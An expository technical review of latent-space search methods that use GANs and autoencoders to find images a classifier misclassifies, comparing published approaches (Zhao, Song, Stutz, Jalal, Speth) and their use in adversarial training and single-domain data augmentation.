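# Latent-space search for images a classifier gets wrong, and its use in adaptive data augmentation

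## What latent-space search is and how it became a way to make training data

Latent-space search is a family of methods for finding images that an image classifier gets wrong. It needs two trained models, the classifier under test (the target classifier) and a generative model that turns a short list of numbers (a latent code) into a realistic image. Changing the code changes the image, so a researcher can try different codes, run the target classifier on each resulting image, and keep the images it mislabels. In adaptive data augmentation, the researcher adds training examples that are hard for the current classifier, trains it further, and then makes new examples that are hard for the updated classifier. Latent-space search can supply these examples, but the two methods developed separately, and the best-known adaptive augmentation scheme does not search latent codes.

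### A digit classifier and its loss

A classifier that recognises handwritten digits makes a good running example. Such classifiers are usually trained on MNIST, which *Inference for Dispersion and Curvature of Random Objects* (2025) describes as 70,000 images of the digits 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 brightness values. It returns a probability for each of the ten digits, and its answer is the digit with the highest probability.

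Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, the loss. The common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct digit. If an image shows a 6 and the classifier gives "6" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. Inside the network, a series of layers first turns the image $x$ into a list of features $g(x)$, the output of the last hidden layer. The final layer holds one weight vector $\theta_j$ for each digit $j$ and scores the features against it. For an image whose true digit is $y$, the loss is then

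$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\theta_y^\top g(x))}{\sum_j \exp(\theta_j^\top g(x))}$$

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training set. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, to choose the direction of the adjustment. The gradient can also be calculated for an image's pixels. Changing the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping the weights fixed, makes the image harder for the classifier.

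In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) trained LeNet, an early neural network for recognizing digits, to 98.71% accuracy on the test set, so it misclassified 129 of 10,000 images. This result gives little information about how LeNet classifies other digits that people could write, and the purpose of a search is to find errors among those.

### Generators, latent codes and inversion

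The first searches used generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A GAN's generator $G$ takes a random vector $z$, called the latent code, and outputs an image $G(z)$. Training teaches a second network, the discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones, and teaches the generator to make images that the discriminator can't tell from real ones. After training, the generator can produce images without the discriminator. In the digit GAN of Zhao and colleagues, the code has 64 numbers. An autoencoder can also supply a generator. Its encoder compresses an image into a code, and its decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code, can serve as the generator. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) uses only 10 numbers per MNIST digit.

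A search often starts from a particular real image, such as a 6 from the test set, and finding the code that reproduces that image is called inversion. An autoencoder can use its encoder for this, but a standard GAN has none, so someone has to solve for the code, typically by gradient descent on the difference between $G(z)$ and the real image. Creswell and Bharath (2016), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, proposed a procedure for any trained GAN whose internals are available, and on MNIST their inverted digits kept both identity and writing style. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network, an inverter, to map an image to its code in one step. Inversion is seldom exact, and if the recovered code yields a slightly different 6, the search begins in a slightly different place. Zhao and colleagues found that adjusting the inverter's code afterwards improved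 the results.

### Why codes might be a better place to look than pixels

An image made of 784 random brightness values looks like static. Images of digits occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and researchers usually assume that they lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. If so, a few quantities such as slant, stroke thickness and loop size would locate any given 6 on it.

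Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between neighbouring images. For MNIST they got 7 to 13, depending on how many neighbours they counted. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image, they got 26 to 43. As a check, they generated images from a GAN with all but 10 entries of the code held fixed, so the true dimension could not exceed 10, and the estimates settled around 10. They also call the manifold hypothesis controversial, and estimates can vary a good deal with the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on images of the digit 1; six gave between 8 and 13, but one gave about 85. The exact figure probably matters less here than the gap between any of these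 numbers and the 784 pixel values in an MNIST image.

A trained generator is a practical approximation of the manifold. Small changes to the code move the image roughly along the manifold, from one plausible 6 to another. But a generator may never produce some styles of handwriting and may produce malformed digits, so a search that uses it can miss those styles and return malformed digits.

### Attacks on pixels and attacks on codes

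The older way to make a hard image is to change the pixels of a real one directly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raised the loss. With brightness running from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, a simple MNIST classifier got 99.9% of the altered test images wrong, and a stronger network got 89.4% wrong, though people can still read such digits. They explain that hundreds of small changes, each lined up with the classifier's weights, add up to a large change in its score.

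Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step. After each one it pulls the image back inside the permitted range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed changes (commonly, no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$) and $\Pi$ is the pulling back. They trained on the results, so that the weights minimise the loss on the worst allowed version of each image. This is adversarial training. Their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

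Because the bound keeps every pixel close to its original value, a 6 presumably stays a 6, and the altered image can keep the original's label without anyone looking at it. But the bound doesn't ensure that the image still looks like something a person would write. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) measured how far such images lie from the manifold and found that they leave it almost at right angles. With handwritten characters, for instance, the attack alters background pixels that have the same value in every real example.

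They then ran the same kind of attack on latent codes. Given an image with code $z$ and label $y$, they looked for the small change $\zeta$ to the code that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\zeta}\ L(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y) \quad \text{with every entry of } \zeta \text{ at most } \eta \text{ in size}$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decoder, $f$ the target classifier and $\eta$ the bound. The resulting images differ from the originals in ways a pen could produce, such as a bolder stroke or an 8 without its tail. Stutz and colleagues call them on-manifold adversarial examples and found them much harder to obtain than those made by changing pixels directly. They also require the original label to remain the most probable one for the new image. If the code for a 5 moves so far that the image shows a 6, the classifier is correct to output "6". A bound on the code alone cannot guarantee that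 the label still holds, because nobody knows in advance how far a code can move before the digit changes. To address this, they used a separate encoder and decoder for each class.

### Two lines of work

Latent-space search began with Zhao and colleagues, who mapped a real image to a latent code, sampled nearby codes, and looked for the closest one whose image changed the classifier's answer. In one example, making the vertical stroke of a 5 fainter was enough for LeNet to classify it as a 3. Because the method uses only the classifier's answers, it also worked on a random forest, which has no gradients.

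Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, searched without a starting image. Their generator takes a label as well as a code, so they could request a 6 and search for a code that produces a 6 the target classifier mislabels. They defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image on which the classifier disagrees with human judgement, however it was made. With no original image to copy a label from, they paid online workers to label the results. Later searches have largely kept this definition but changed the methods. *VENOM* (2025) describes a move from GANs to diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in stages, because GAN-based attacks gave poor images and low success rates on large datasets. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, set out to map whole regions of failing inputs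 instead of collecting single failures.

The work on data augmentation grew out of adversarial training. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues were already updating their hard examples as the model changed. They compared the procedure to active learning, in which a model selects new points for a human to label, except that their procedure copied each label from a nearby image. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) changed the purpose to training classifiers that work on kinds of images absent from the training data.

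In this literature, a domain is a distribution that images come from. The source domain supplies the training data, and an unseen domain appears only at test time. Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other collections: SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-rendered digits) and USPS (handwritten digits from post codes). All five collections show the same ten digits, but a classifier can do very well on one and badly on another. Training on a single source to do well on unseen domains is now called single domain generalization. It is harder than domain adaptation, where the researcher has at least some unlabelled images from the target domain. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) still uses the same five collections with the same 10,000 training images.

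Volpi and colleagues had no data from the other domains, so they generated their own. In each round, they altered training images to raise the current model's loss, added the altered images to the training set, and trained on the enlarged set. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) lists this scheme alongside later ones that add an autoencoder or replace the pixel changes with learned transformations.

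*The Robust Manifold Defense*, by Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), had already brought the two lines of work close together. They searched for pairs of latent codes whose images look alike but receive very different outputs from the classifier, and used those pairs in adversarial training. They argued that searching over codes is an easier optimisation problem than searching over images, because a code has far fewer entries.

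### Two meanings of "latent"

The two lines of work use some of the same terms for different things. Zhao and colleagues search a "semantic space" made up of a generator's latent codes. Volpi and colleagues use "semantic space" to mean the last hidden layer of the target classifier, the features $g(x)$ from the loss above. Both papers also use the letter $z$. Because hidden layers are commonly called latent representations too, it is easy to mistake the Volpi scheme for a latent-space search.

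This method uses gradient steps to change the pixels of a training image directly. It has no generator, so it is not latent-space search. Features are used only to compute a penalty, which grows with the distance between the features of the altered image and those of the original. This is meant to let the pixels change a great deal, for instance by gaining colour, while the features, and hopefully the digit, stay roughly the same.

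Every latent code decodes into an image that someone can look at, whereas a feature vector comes with no decoder. A frozen generator produces the same image from a given code throughout the classifier's training, but the feature space changes with every update to the classifier's weights, and so do the distances measured in it. The Volpi scheme also has nothing to keep the altered image near the data manifold, as a good generator would. It is safest to use "latent space" for the generator's codes and "feature space" for the classifier's last hidden layer.

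### The working loop and its three aims

Together, the two lines of work suggest a loop: generate images that the target classifier gets wrong, check that they are real errors, train on them, and repeat against the updated classifier. Slack and colleagues carried out the first three steps on MNIST. They encoded the training images, added a little noise to the codes, decoded them, and kept every image whose predicted label differed from the original's. The codes of these failures bunched together, so the team clustered them. One cluster held skinny 6s that the classifier labelled as 1s. A person then looked at samples from each cluster, decided whether it was a genuine failure, and gave the whole cluster one label. The team then fine-tuned the classifier on the original data plus the labelled failures. Test accuracy rose from 98.3% to 99.1%, although some of that gain may come from further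 training on the original data.

Few methods include all four steps. Slack and colleagues describe a single pass. Volpi and colleagues repeat the process, but they copy each label from the original image without checking it.

People run all or part of the loop for three reasons. The first is to find errors, in which case the training step is optional and the measure is how many distinct, genuine failures the search finds. The second is to make the classifier resist attacks, and the measure is its accuracy against a stated attack within a stated bound. Jalal and colleagues report that adding latent-code pairs to adversarial training raised MNIST accuracy under one such attack from a previous best of 91.88% to 96.26%. The third is to make the classifier perform well on new domains, and the measure is, for example, its accuracy on SVHN after training only on MNIST.

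Progress on one aim need not carry over to another. The best published pixel attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues succeeded 10.4% of the time, while the latent search of Song and colleagues succeeded 85.2% of the time. The attacks work under different constraints, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) likewise found no positive association between robustness to pixel changes and robustness to changes in the latent code. Stutz and colleagues attribute the difference to where the errors lie. On-manifold errors are ordinary mistakes on images the classifier could plausibly encounter, so training on them should improve ordinary accuracy, whereas pixel-space adversarial examples lie off the manifold, away from ordinary test images. Images from an unseen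 domain may also lie off the source domain's manifold, in directions that neither kind of attack explores.

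## Searching GANs and autoencoders for misclassified images

Four procedures from 2017 and 2018 became the model for later searches with GANs and autoencoders. They differ mainly in how they choose the next latent code to try, which depends on their access to the classifier. Zhao and colleagues use only the classifier's outputs, so they have to sample codes at random. The other three groups also use its weights, which lets them calculate which change to the code raises the loss fastest.

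### Random search around a real image

The generator of Zhao and colleagues is a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN). Its discriminator, called the critic, gives each image a numerical score instead of a verdict of real or fake, and the generator learns to close the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. This makes training more stable. Once the generator $G$ is finished, they train the inverter $I$ by minimising

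$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(I(x)) - x\| \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|z - I(G(z))\|$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real images $x$ on the left and over random codes $z$ on the right. The left-hand term takes a real image to a code and back and measures how much the image has changed. The right-hand term takes a random code to an image and back and measures how much the code has changed. For images they set $\lambda = 1$. With the left-hand term alone, the inverter could assign real images to codes far from any that the generator received in training. Those training codes came from a standard normal distribution, and the right-hand term keeps the inverter's output close to it.

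The search then looks for the nearest code whose image changes the classifier's answer:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\ \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's prediction for the original image. The search doesn't use the true label, so it needs no labelled data, but it can return images that the classifier gets right. If the classifier already misclassifies a 6 as a 0, the nearest image with a different prediction may be one that it classifies correctly. If inversion is so poor that the reconstructed 6 already gets a different prediction from the original, the search stops almost immediately, and its result reflects the inverter more than the classifier.

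The simpler of their two algorithms widens the search radius step by step. It draws $N$ random codes whose distance from $I(x)$ lies between 0 and $\Delta r$, decodes them, and runs the classifier on each image. If every prediction matches $f(x)$, it draws another $N$ codes at distances between $\Delta r$ and $2\Delta r$, and so on. Once some predictions differ from $f(x)$, it returns the code closest to $I(x)$ among those that produced them.

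The image experiments widened the search radius in steps of $\Delta r = 0.01$ and sampled $N = 5{,}000$ codes at each step. If the classifier's prediction for a particular 6 first changes at a radius of 0.30, the search has taken 30 steps and made about 150,000 queries to the classifier for that one image. The average distance over 100 test digits was larger, at 1.24 for a random forest of five decision trees and 1.61 for LeNet. Widening the radius that far takes about 620,000 queries for the forest and 805,000 for LeNet.

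Zhao and colleagues call the faster algorithm hybrid shrinking search. It first draws 5,000 codes from the whole ball up to an upper limit, say a radius of 2. If the closest code that changes the classifier's answer lies at 1.7, the ball shrinks to 1.7 and the search draws another 5,000 codes inside it. If a draw finds no such code, the search drops the inner half of the range and samples the outer half more densely. Once the range is narrower than $\Delta r$, it samples thin shells just inside the best radius found so far and stops after a set number of failures in a row. They report that this is about four times faster with similar results. If the saving comes entirely from making fewer queries, the 6 at radius 0.30 takes about 37,500 queries, and an average LeNet digit about 200,000.

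Both algorithms can overestimate the distance to the nearest error. Random directions in a 64-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so few samples point anywhere near the most damaging direction. Suppose the classifier's answer changes once the code has moved a distance $d$ along one particular direction. The best of 5,000 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.43 with that direction, so a widening search would first cross the boundary at roughly $2d$. In practice, several directions probably lead to nearby errors, which would make the overestimate smaller.

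Even so, the distances seem to be useful for comparing classifiers. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 digit classifiers that differed in layer size, regularisation and amount of training data, and the more accurate ones had errors further away on average. A team could use these distances to rank models without labelled test data, if it used the same generator and search settings for every model.

They also ran the search on colour photographs of churches and towers, at 64 by 64 pixels and with codes of 128 numbers, against a weak classifier with 71.3% test accuracy. To change the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case changed a tree into a tower. That last image arguably does show a tower, so the classifier's new answer may be right. The WGAN takes no class label as input, so only the short distance from the original code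 keeps the new code inside the original class.

### Requesting a class and starting from noise

Song and colleagues deal with this by using an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator $g(z, y)$ takes a code $z$ and a class $y$. An auxiliary classifier $c$ learns to classify real and generated images, and the generator's loss falls when $c$ classifies the generated image as $y$. They trained the AC-GAN on all the images in each dataset, including the test images, because they assumed that an attacker can collect plenty of data. The target classifiers were trained only on the training images.

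To find a 6 that the target classifier $f$ reads as a 1, they draw a random code $z^0$, fix the source class at 6 and the target class at 1, and adjust the code by gradient descent on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$$

with

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0\}$$

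$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident that the requested 6 is a 1.

$\mathcal{L}_1$ sets a soft limit on how far the code moves from its random start. Each of the $m$ entries can move by up to $\epsilon$ without penalty, and the penalty grows in proportion to any movement beyond that. Without this term, every search for a given class might end at the same image, whatever the starting code. On MNIST, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and $\lambda_1$ is 50 for the attack on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. If every entry of the code moves 0.1 beyond $\epsilon$, the penalty is $50 \times 0.1 = 5$, which equals the value of $\mathcal{L}_0$ when the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.7%.

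$\mathcal{L}_2$ rises when the auxiliary classifier $c$ no longer classifies the image as a 6. Song and colleagues hypothesize that $c$ and $f$ make largely unrelated mistakes, so an image that fools $f$ but that $c$ still classifies as a 6 is probably a 6. They set the term's weight, $\lambda_2$, to 0 in every MNIST attack, so the loss there has two parts instead of three, and only the generator's label input keeps the image in its class. They used a weight of 100 for house numbers (SVHN) and for telling male from female faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

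The search runs for a fixed number of gradient steps, between 100 and 500 depending on the dataset and classifier. If the classifier then predicts the target class, the search ends. Otherwise, it restarts from a newly drawn $z^0$. A small change to $\mathcal{L}_0$ makes the attack untargeted, so that any wrong digit counts as a success.

An optional extension adds a little noise to each pixel of the generated image, giving $g(z,y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau)$. The search adjusts $\tau$, which has one entry per pixel, along with the code. Because $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$, which was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other datasets. The extended method therefore searches both latent space and pixel space. It would become an ordinary pixel attack if the generator were replaced with a list of test images and the code with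 a position in that list. The noise had no consistent effect on the success rate against the classifier under attack, raising it by 7.4 percentage points on SVHN and lowering it by 4.4 on CelebA.

Song and colleagues explain why small moves in the code can change the answer by adapting the argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made for pixels. For a classifier with two classes, suppose that the score it assigns to a generated image is roughly linear in the code:

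$$s(g(z,y)) \approx w^\top z + b$$

Moving each entry of $z$ by $\delta$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights, because all the contributions have the same sign. With 100 entries, weights of size 0.05 and a step of 0.1, each entry contributes only 0.005, but the score moves by $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. If the score is in log-odds, a change of that size is enough to take a prediction from 62% to 50%.

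With the same numbers but a random sign for the change in each dimension, most contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only $\sqrt{100} \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, a tenth as much as when the signs follow the gradient. The gradient's advantage grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. A generator is far from linear, though, so the approximation holds only close to the current code. In practice, the search therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

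These gradients run from the classifier's output back through the classifier and the generator to the code, so the attacker needs the classifier's weights. Someone without them could search on a stand-in classifier and hope that the images found also fool the target. Song and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with MNIST images they had made against Mądry and colleagues' network, using only those that human workers had confirmed. An ordinarily trained network of a different design, which scored 99.3% on real digits, correctly classified 92.7% of these images, or 73.8% of those with added pixel noise. Most of the images therefore failed to fool the second network, though noise made them transfer better.

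### Gradient steps inside a fixed bound

Stutz and colleagues return to searching around a real image, but with gradients and a hard limit on the change. Their generative model is a VAE-GAN. The first half of the name stands for variational autoencoder, an autoencoder whose encoder gives a mean and a spread for each entry of the code, and whose training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. Images from a plain variational autoencoder tend to be blurry, so a VAE-GAN adds a discriminator $\mathrm{dis}$ that pushes the decoder towards sharper ones. The encoder and decoder minimise, respectively,

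$$\lambda\|x - \mathrm{dec}(z)\|_1 + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\|x - \mathrm{dec}(z)\|_1 - \log \mathrm{dis}(\mathrm{dec}(z))$$

In both, $\lambda$ sets the weight on accurate reconstruction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes $q(z|x)$ is from the standard normal $p(z)$. The discriminator term falls as the discriminator becomes more confident that the decoded image is real. They trained one such model per class with codes of only 10 numbers, so a search that starts from a 6 uses a decoder trained only on 6s.

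To find the most damaging change $\zeta$ with no entry above $\eta$ in size, they use projected gradient descent (PGD) on the code instead of the pixels:

$$\zeta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\eta,\,\eta]}\big(\zeta^{t} + \alpha\, u^{t}\big)$$

Here $u^t$ is a direction computed from the gradient of $L(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta^t)), y)$ with respect to $\zeta^t$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps every entry within the bound. In the simplest version, $u^t$ is the sign of each entry of the gradient. Stutz and colleagues use Adam, a common optimiser that averages gradients over recent steps. They also keep every entry of $z + \zeta$ between $-2$ and $2$, because the decoder was trained on few codes outside that range.

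With $\eta = 0.3$, the search starts from a random point inside the bound, takes up to 40 steps with a learning rate of 0.005, and stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. Under Adam, each step moves an entry by roughly the learning rate, so 40 steps can move it about 0.2 within a range 0.6 wide. A single run therefore can't cross the whole region, which makes random restarts matter more than they might seem to. The search uses five random starting points, for a total of at most 200 gradient steps per image. Each step takes as much computation as a few ordinary queries, because it runs both networks forwards and then backwards, but the total is still far below that of the hundreds of thousands of queries random search needs.

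The method requires the true label to choose the right decoder, the classifier's weights to get the gradient, and enough images of each class to train a separate model. How realistic the images look depends on those models. On handwritten characters, the search made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8, but on CelebA most of the images it found were not very realistic.

To see what happens without that limitation, Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset with an exact decoder. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. The latent code consists of the letter, the typeface and those amounts, and the decoder is the program that draws the letter. If the letter and typeface are held fixed, a search over the remaining entries can only tilt, stretch or move the letter, so a faulty generator can't explain the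 errors that the search still found.

### Pairs of codes with nearly identical images

Jalal and colleagues' "overpowered attack" searches for two codes at once. It grew out of a defence against pixel attacks. The defence replaces each image with the closest one the generator can make, and classifies the replacement, to try to remove the attacker's changes, which a generator of clean digits can't reproduce.

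To attack the defence, one would need a real image $x$ and an altered version $x'$ at most $\epsilon$ away, whose replacements $G(z)$ and $G(z')$ get different answers. Suppose that each replacement lies within $\eta$ of the image it replaces. Going from $G(z)$ to $x$, from $x$ to $x'$ and from $x'$ to $G(z')$ covers a distance of at most $\eta + \epsilon + \eta$, so the two replacements can't be further apart than $2\eta + \epsilon$. Jalal and colleagues therefore drop the real images and search directly for the worst pair of generated ones:

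$$\max_{z,\,z'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(z)),\, C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2^2 \le (2\eta+\epsilon)^2$$

where $C$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much its two outputs differ. The word "overpowered" refers to the attacker's freedom to choose both images. If even this search finds only small differences, no real pair within the stated distances can do worse. That guarantee depends on solving the maximisation exactly, which gradient methods can't promise.

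The limit applies to the images, not the codes, so the search can't enforce it by clipping the codes. They use a Lagrange multiplier, a variable weight on the constraint, and solve

$$\max_{z,\,z'}\ \min_{\lambda \le 0}\ \|C(G(z)) - C(G(z'))\|_2^2 + \lambda\big(\|G(z) - G(z')\|_2^2 - (2\eta+\epsilon)^2\big)$$

When the images are too far apart, the bracket is positive, so the inner minimisation makes $\lambda$ more negative and the penalty pushes the images back together. When they are close enough, $\lambda$ returns towards 0 and the search can focus on separating the classifier's outputs. The search alternates between updating the two sets of variables, with much larger steps for $\lambda$.

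For a classifier of male and female faces on CelebA, they ran this for 10,000 iterations with a limit of about 0.0002 on the average squared difference per colour value. Because the penalty doesn't enforce the limit exactly, they accepted pairs below 0.0005. By the end, 93% of the pairs met this looser limit, and the classifier gave different predictions for the two images in 57% of those, or about 53% of all pairs. On MNIST, where they wanted pairs for training, they stopped after 500 updates.

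The search uses no labels. It relies on pairs of almost identical images that the classifier puts in different classes, such as male and female, which suggests that at least one answer is wrong without showing which. But many of the CelebA pairs had features of both classes, with small differences such as a little facial hair. If people would find a face hard to classify, the pair doesn't show a clear error, only that the classifier's output changes abruptly where its confidence should be low.

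They also made a version that starts from a real image, to break DefenseGAN, a published defence of the kind described above. It fixes a test digit $x$ and searches for one code whose image stays within a set distance of $x$ and fools the defended classifier. DefenseGAN chooses its replacement with some randomness, so the search adds random noise to the generated image and averages the loss over 100 draws at every step. This attack reduced DefenseGAN's accuracy on MNIST to 3%, compared with 55% under an earlier attack with the same distance limit.

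### Random, gradient and evolutionary search

The four procedures use different generators, bounds and classifiers, so their results can't show which kind of search is best. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in a software-testing paper, *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, where they tested random sampling and latent PGD with the same decoder and classifiers. Their generative model is a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder receives a class label along with the code. Their main dataset, GTSRB, contains photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign.

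The random baseline draws a code, requests a class, and counts a failure when the classifier predicts a different class. The search starts from the same kind of random code and takes 20 signed gradient steps of 0.05, keeping every entry within 0.5 of its starting value. This raised the failure rate from 7.8% to 75.9% for one traffic-sign classifier and from 1.7% to 44.2% for a more accurate one. On MNIST, the rate rose from 0.2% to 14.7% for one classifier and from 0.3% to 23.9% for another, increases of about 70 and 75 times. So gradients help most, proportionally, when errors are rare and most random samples are wasted. The 86,000 traffic-sign tests took about 7 minutes on a desktop graphics card, or about 5 milliseconds per test.

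People did not check these failures, so some of the images may not show the requested sign. The comparison is also against plain random sampling, without the widening or shrinking radius of Zhao and colleagues. But *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) also reports that adding random noise to the codes of face and scene images was a very inefficient way to find errors, while PGD found changes so small they are hard to see.

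Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, scores each with a fitness function, and forms the next population by recombining the best ones and altering them at random. It needs no gradients, and it wastes less effort than random sampling because it uses past results to guide the next guesses. A search for misclassified images could use the classifier's loss as the fitness.

The published examples mostly optimise something other than the classifier's errors. In *Towards Latent Space Exploration for Classifier Improvement*, Correia, Fernandes and Machado (2020) ran a genetic algorithm over the codes of a GAN to enlarge a medical dataset of 216 images of sperm heads. Each candidate was a set of 40 codes, and its fitness depended on how much the 40 images differed from the average image of the enlarged dataset. The algorithm therefore searched for variety, without using the target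 classifier. With 20 candidates, 500 generations and 40 images per candidate, it scores about 400,000 images to produce 40. If the fitness were a classifier's loss, the search would need about 400,000 queries, or 10,000 per image kept.

Speth and colleagues cite a search by Byun and colleagues that is closer to the purpose here. It uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate codes through the latent space, drawing each towards the best codes found so far. Its fitness function favours images on which the classifier is uncertain and codes close to zero, where the decoder is most reliable. The search took nearly an hour to produce 10,000 MNIST tests, while the gradient search took less than 30 seconds. Much of that hour was spent measuring uncertainty, which requires running the classifier many times per image, so the timings are weak evidence about the speed of particle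 swarm optimisation itself.

The table below sets out the main choices in each method that searches for errors.

| Method | Generative model | Start | Limit on the change | Access to the classifier | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | WGAN with inverter | Real image | None; returns the nearest code found | Answers only | 5,000 queries per 0.01 of radius, or about a quarter of that with the shrinking search |
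| Song and colleagues | AC-GAN | Random code and chosen class | Penalty on distance from the start | Weights | 100 to 500 gradient steps per start |
| Stutz and colleagues | One VAE-GAN per class | Real image with label | 0.3 per code entry | Weights | Up to 200 gradient steps |
| Jalal and colleagues | GAN or variational autoencoder | Two codes | Distance between the two images | Weights | 500 to 10,000 updates |
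| Speth and colleagues | Conditional variational autoencoder | Random code and chosen class | 0.5 per code entry | Weights | 20 gradient steps |

A team that has the classifier's weights has little reason to use random search except as a baseline. Without the weights, the choice of method depends largely on whether the classifier returns probabilities or only a label. If it returns probabilities, the team can estimate the gradient by changing one entry of the latent code at a time and measuring the change in loss. This takes 64 extra queries per gradient for a code of 64 numbers, compared with 784 for the pixels of an MNIST image. If it returns only a label, the team can't see any effect on the loss until the label changes, so sampling around the starting code is the natural choice.

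### Real or generated starting points

A search that starts from a real image can be used to measure properties of that image, such as its distance from the nearest misclassified image. However, it depends on inversion and can only explore the neighbourhoods of images already collected. Starting from noise avoids inversion error and provides unlimited starting points, but the search is limited by the generator's flaws.

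*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* ran the same search from reconstructed photographs and from generated faces. For an ordinarily trained face classifier, the smallest change to the latent code that altered the classifier's answer averaged 0.097 from reconstructed photographs and 0.069 from generated faces. (These are lengths divided by the square root of the number of entries in the code, so a typical random code has a length of 1.) The paper attributes the difference to the lower quality of the generated faces, which reduces the classifier's confidence before the search begins. If so, a search that starts from noise will look more productive than one that starts from real images, partly because of the generator's flaws.

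### Norms and radii

A bound on the code can limit the change in each entry, as in the work of Stutz and colleagues and of Speth and colleagues, or it can limit the overall length of the change (its $\ell_2$ norm). The same value is stricter as an $\ell_2$ limit. If every entry can move by 0.3, a code of 10 numbers can move a total distance of $0.3\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$, and a code of 64 numbers can move 2.4. Stutz and colleagues kept the value 0.3 when they switched to an $\ell_2$ limit, which restricts a code of 10 numbers much more tightly. Radii from different papers are comparable only if the norm, the number of entries and preferably the generator are the same.

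A reason to prefer the $\ell_2$ norm when the codes follow a normal distribution is that changes of equal length are equally likely under normally distributed noise, so a limit on length also limits how unlikely the change is. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* uses this relationship to choose its bound and searches for the smallest successful change with a gradient version of the shrinking idea. PGD starts with a large radius, and each restart limits the change to the length of the last successful one.

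Staying close to the start doesn't guarantee a likely code, because a change usually makes the code longer, and long codes are rare in the generator's training. To compensate, the same paper shortens the code before searching:

$$l' = \frac{l}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}} + \Delta l$$

where $l$ is the original code, $\Delta l$ is the change that the search is looking for, and $\epsilon$ now sets the amount of shortening. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the code loses about 11% of its length, and with $\epsilon = 1$ about 29%. Shorter codes decode into more average-looking members of the class. On CelebA, roughly half of the smallest successful changes contained visible flaws at the milder setting, and the images looked better at the stronger one. The cost is that the search no longer starts at the image it was given, but at a blander version of it.

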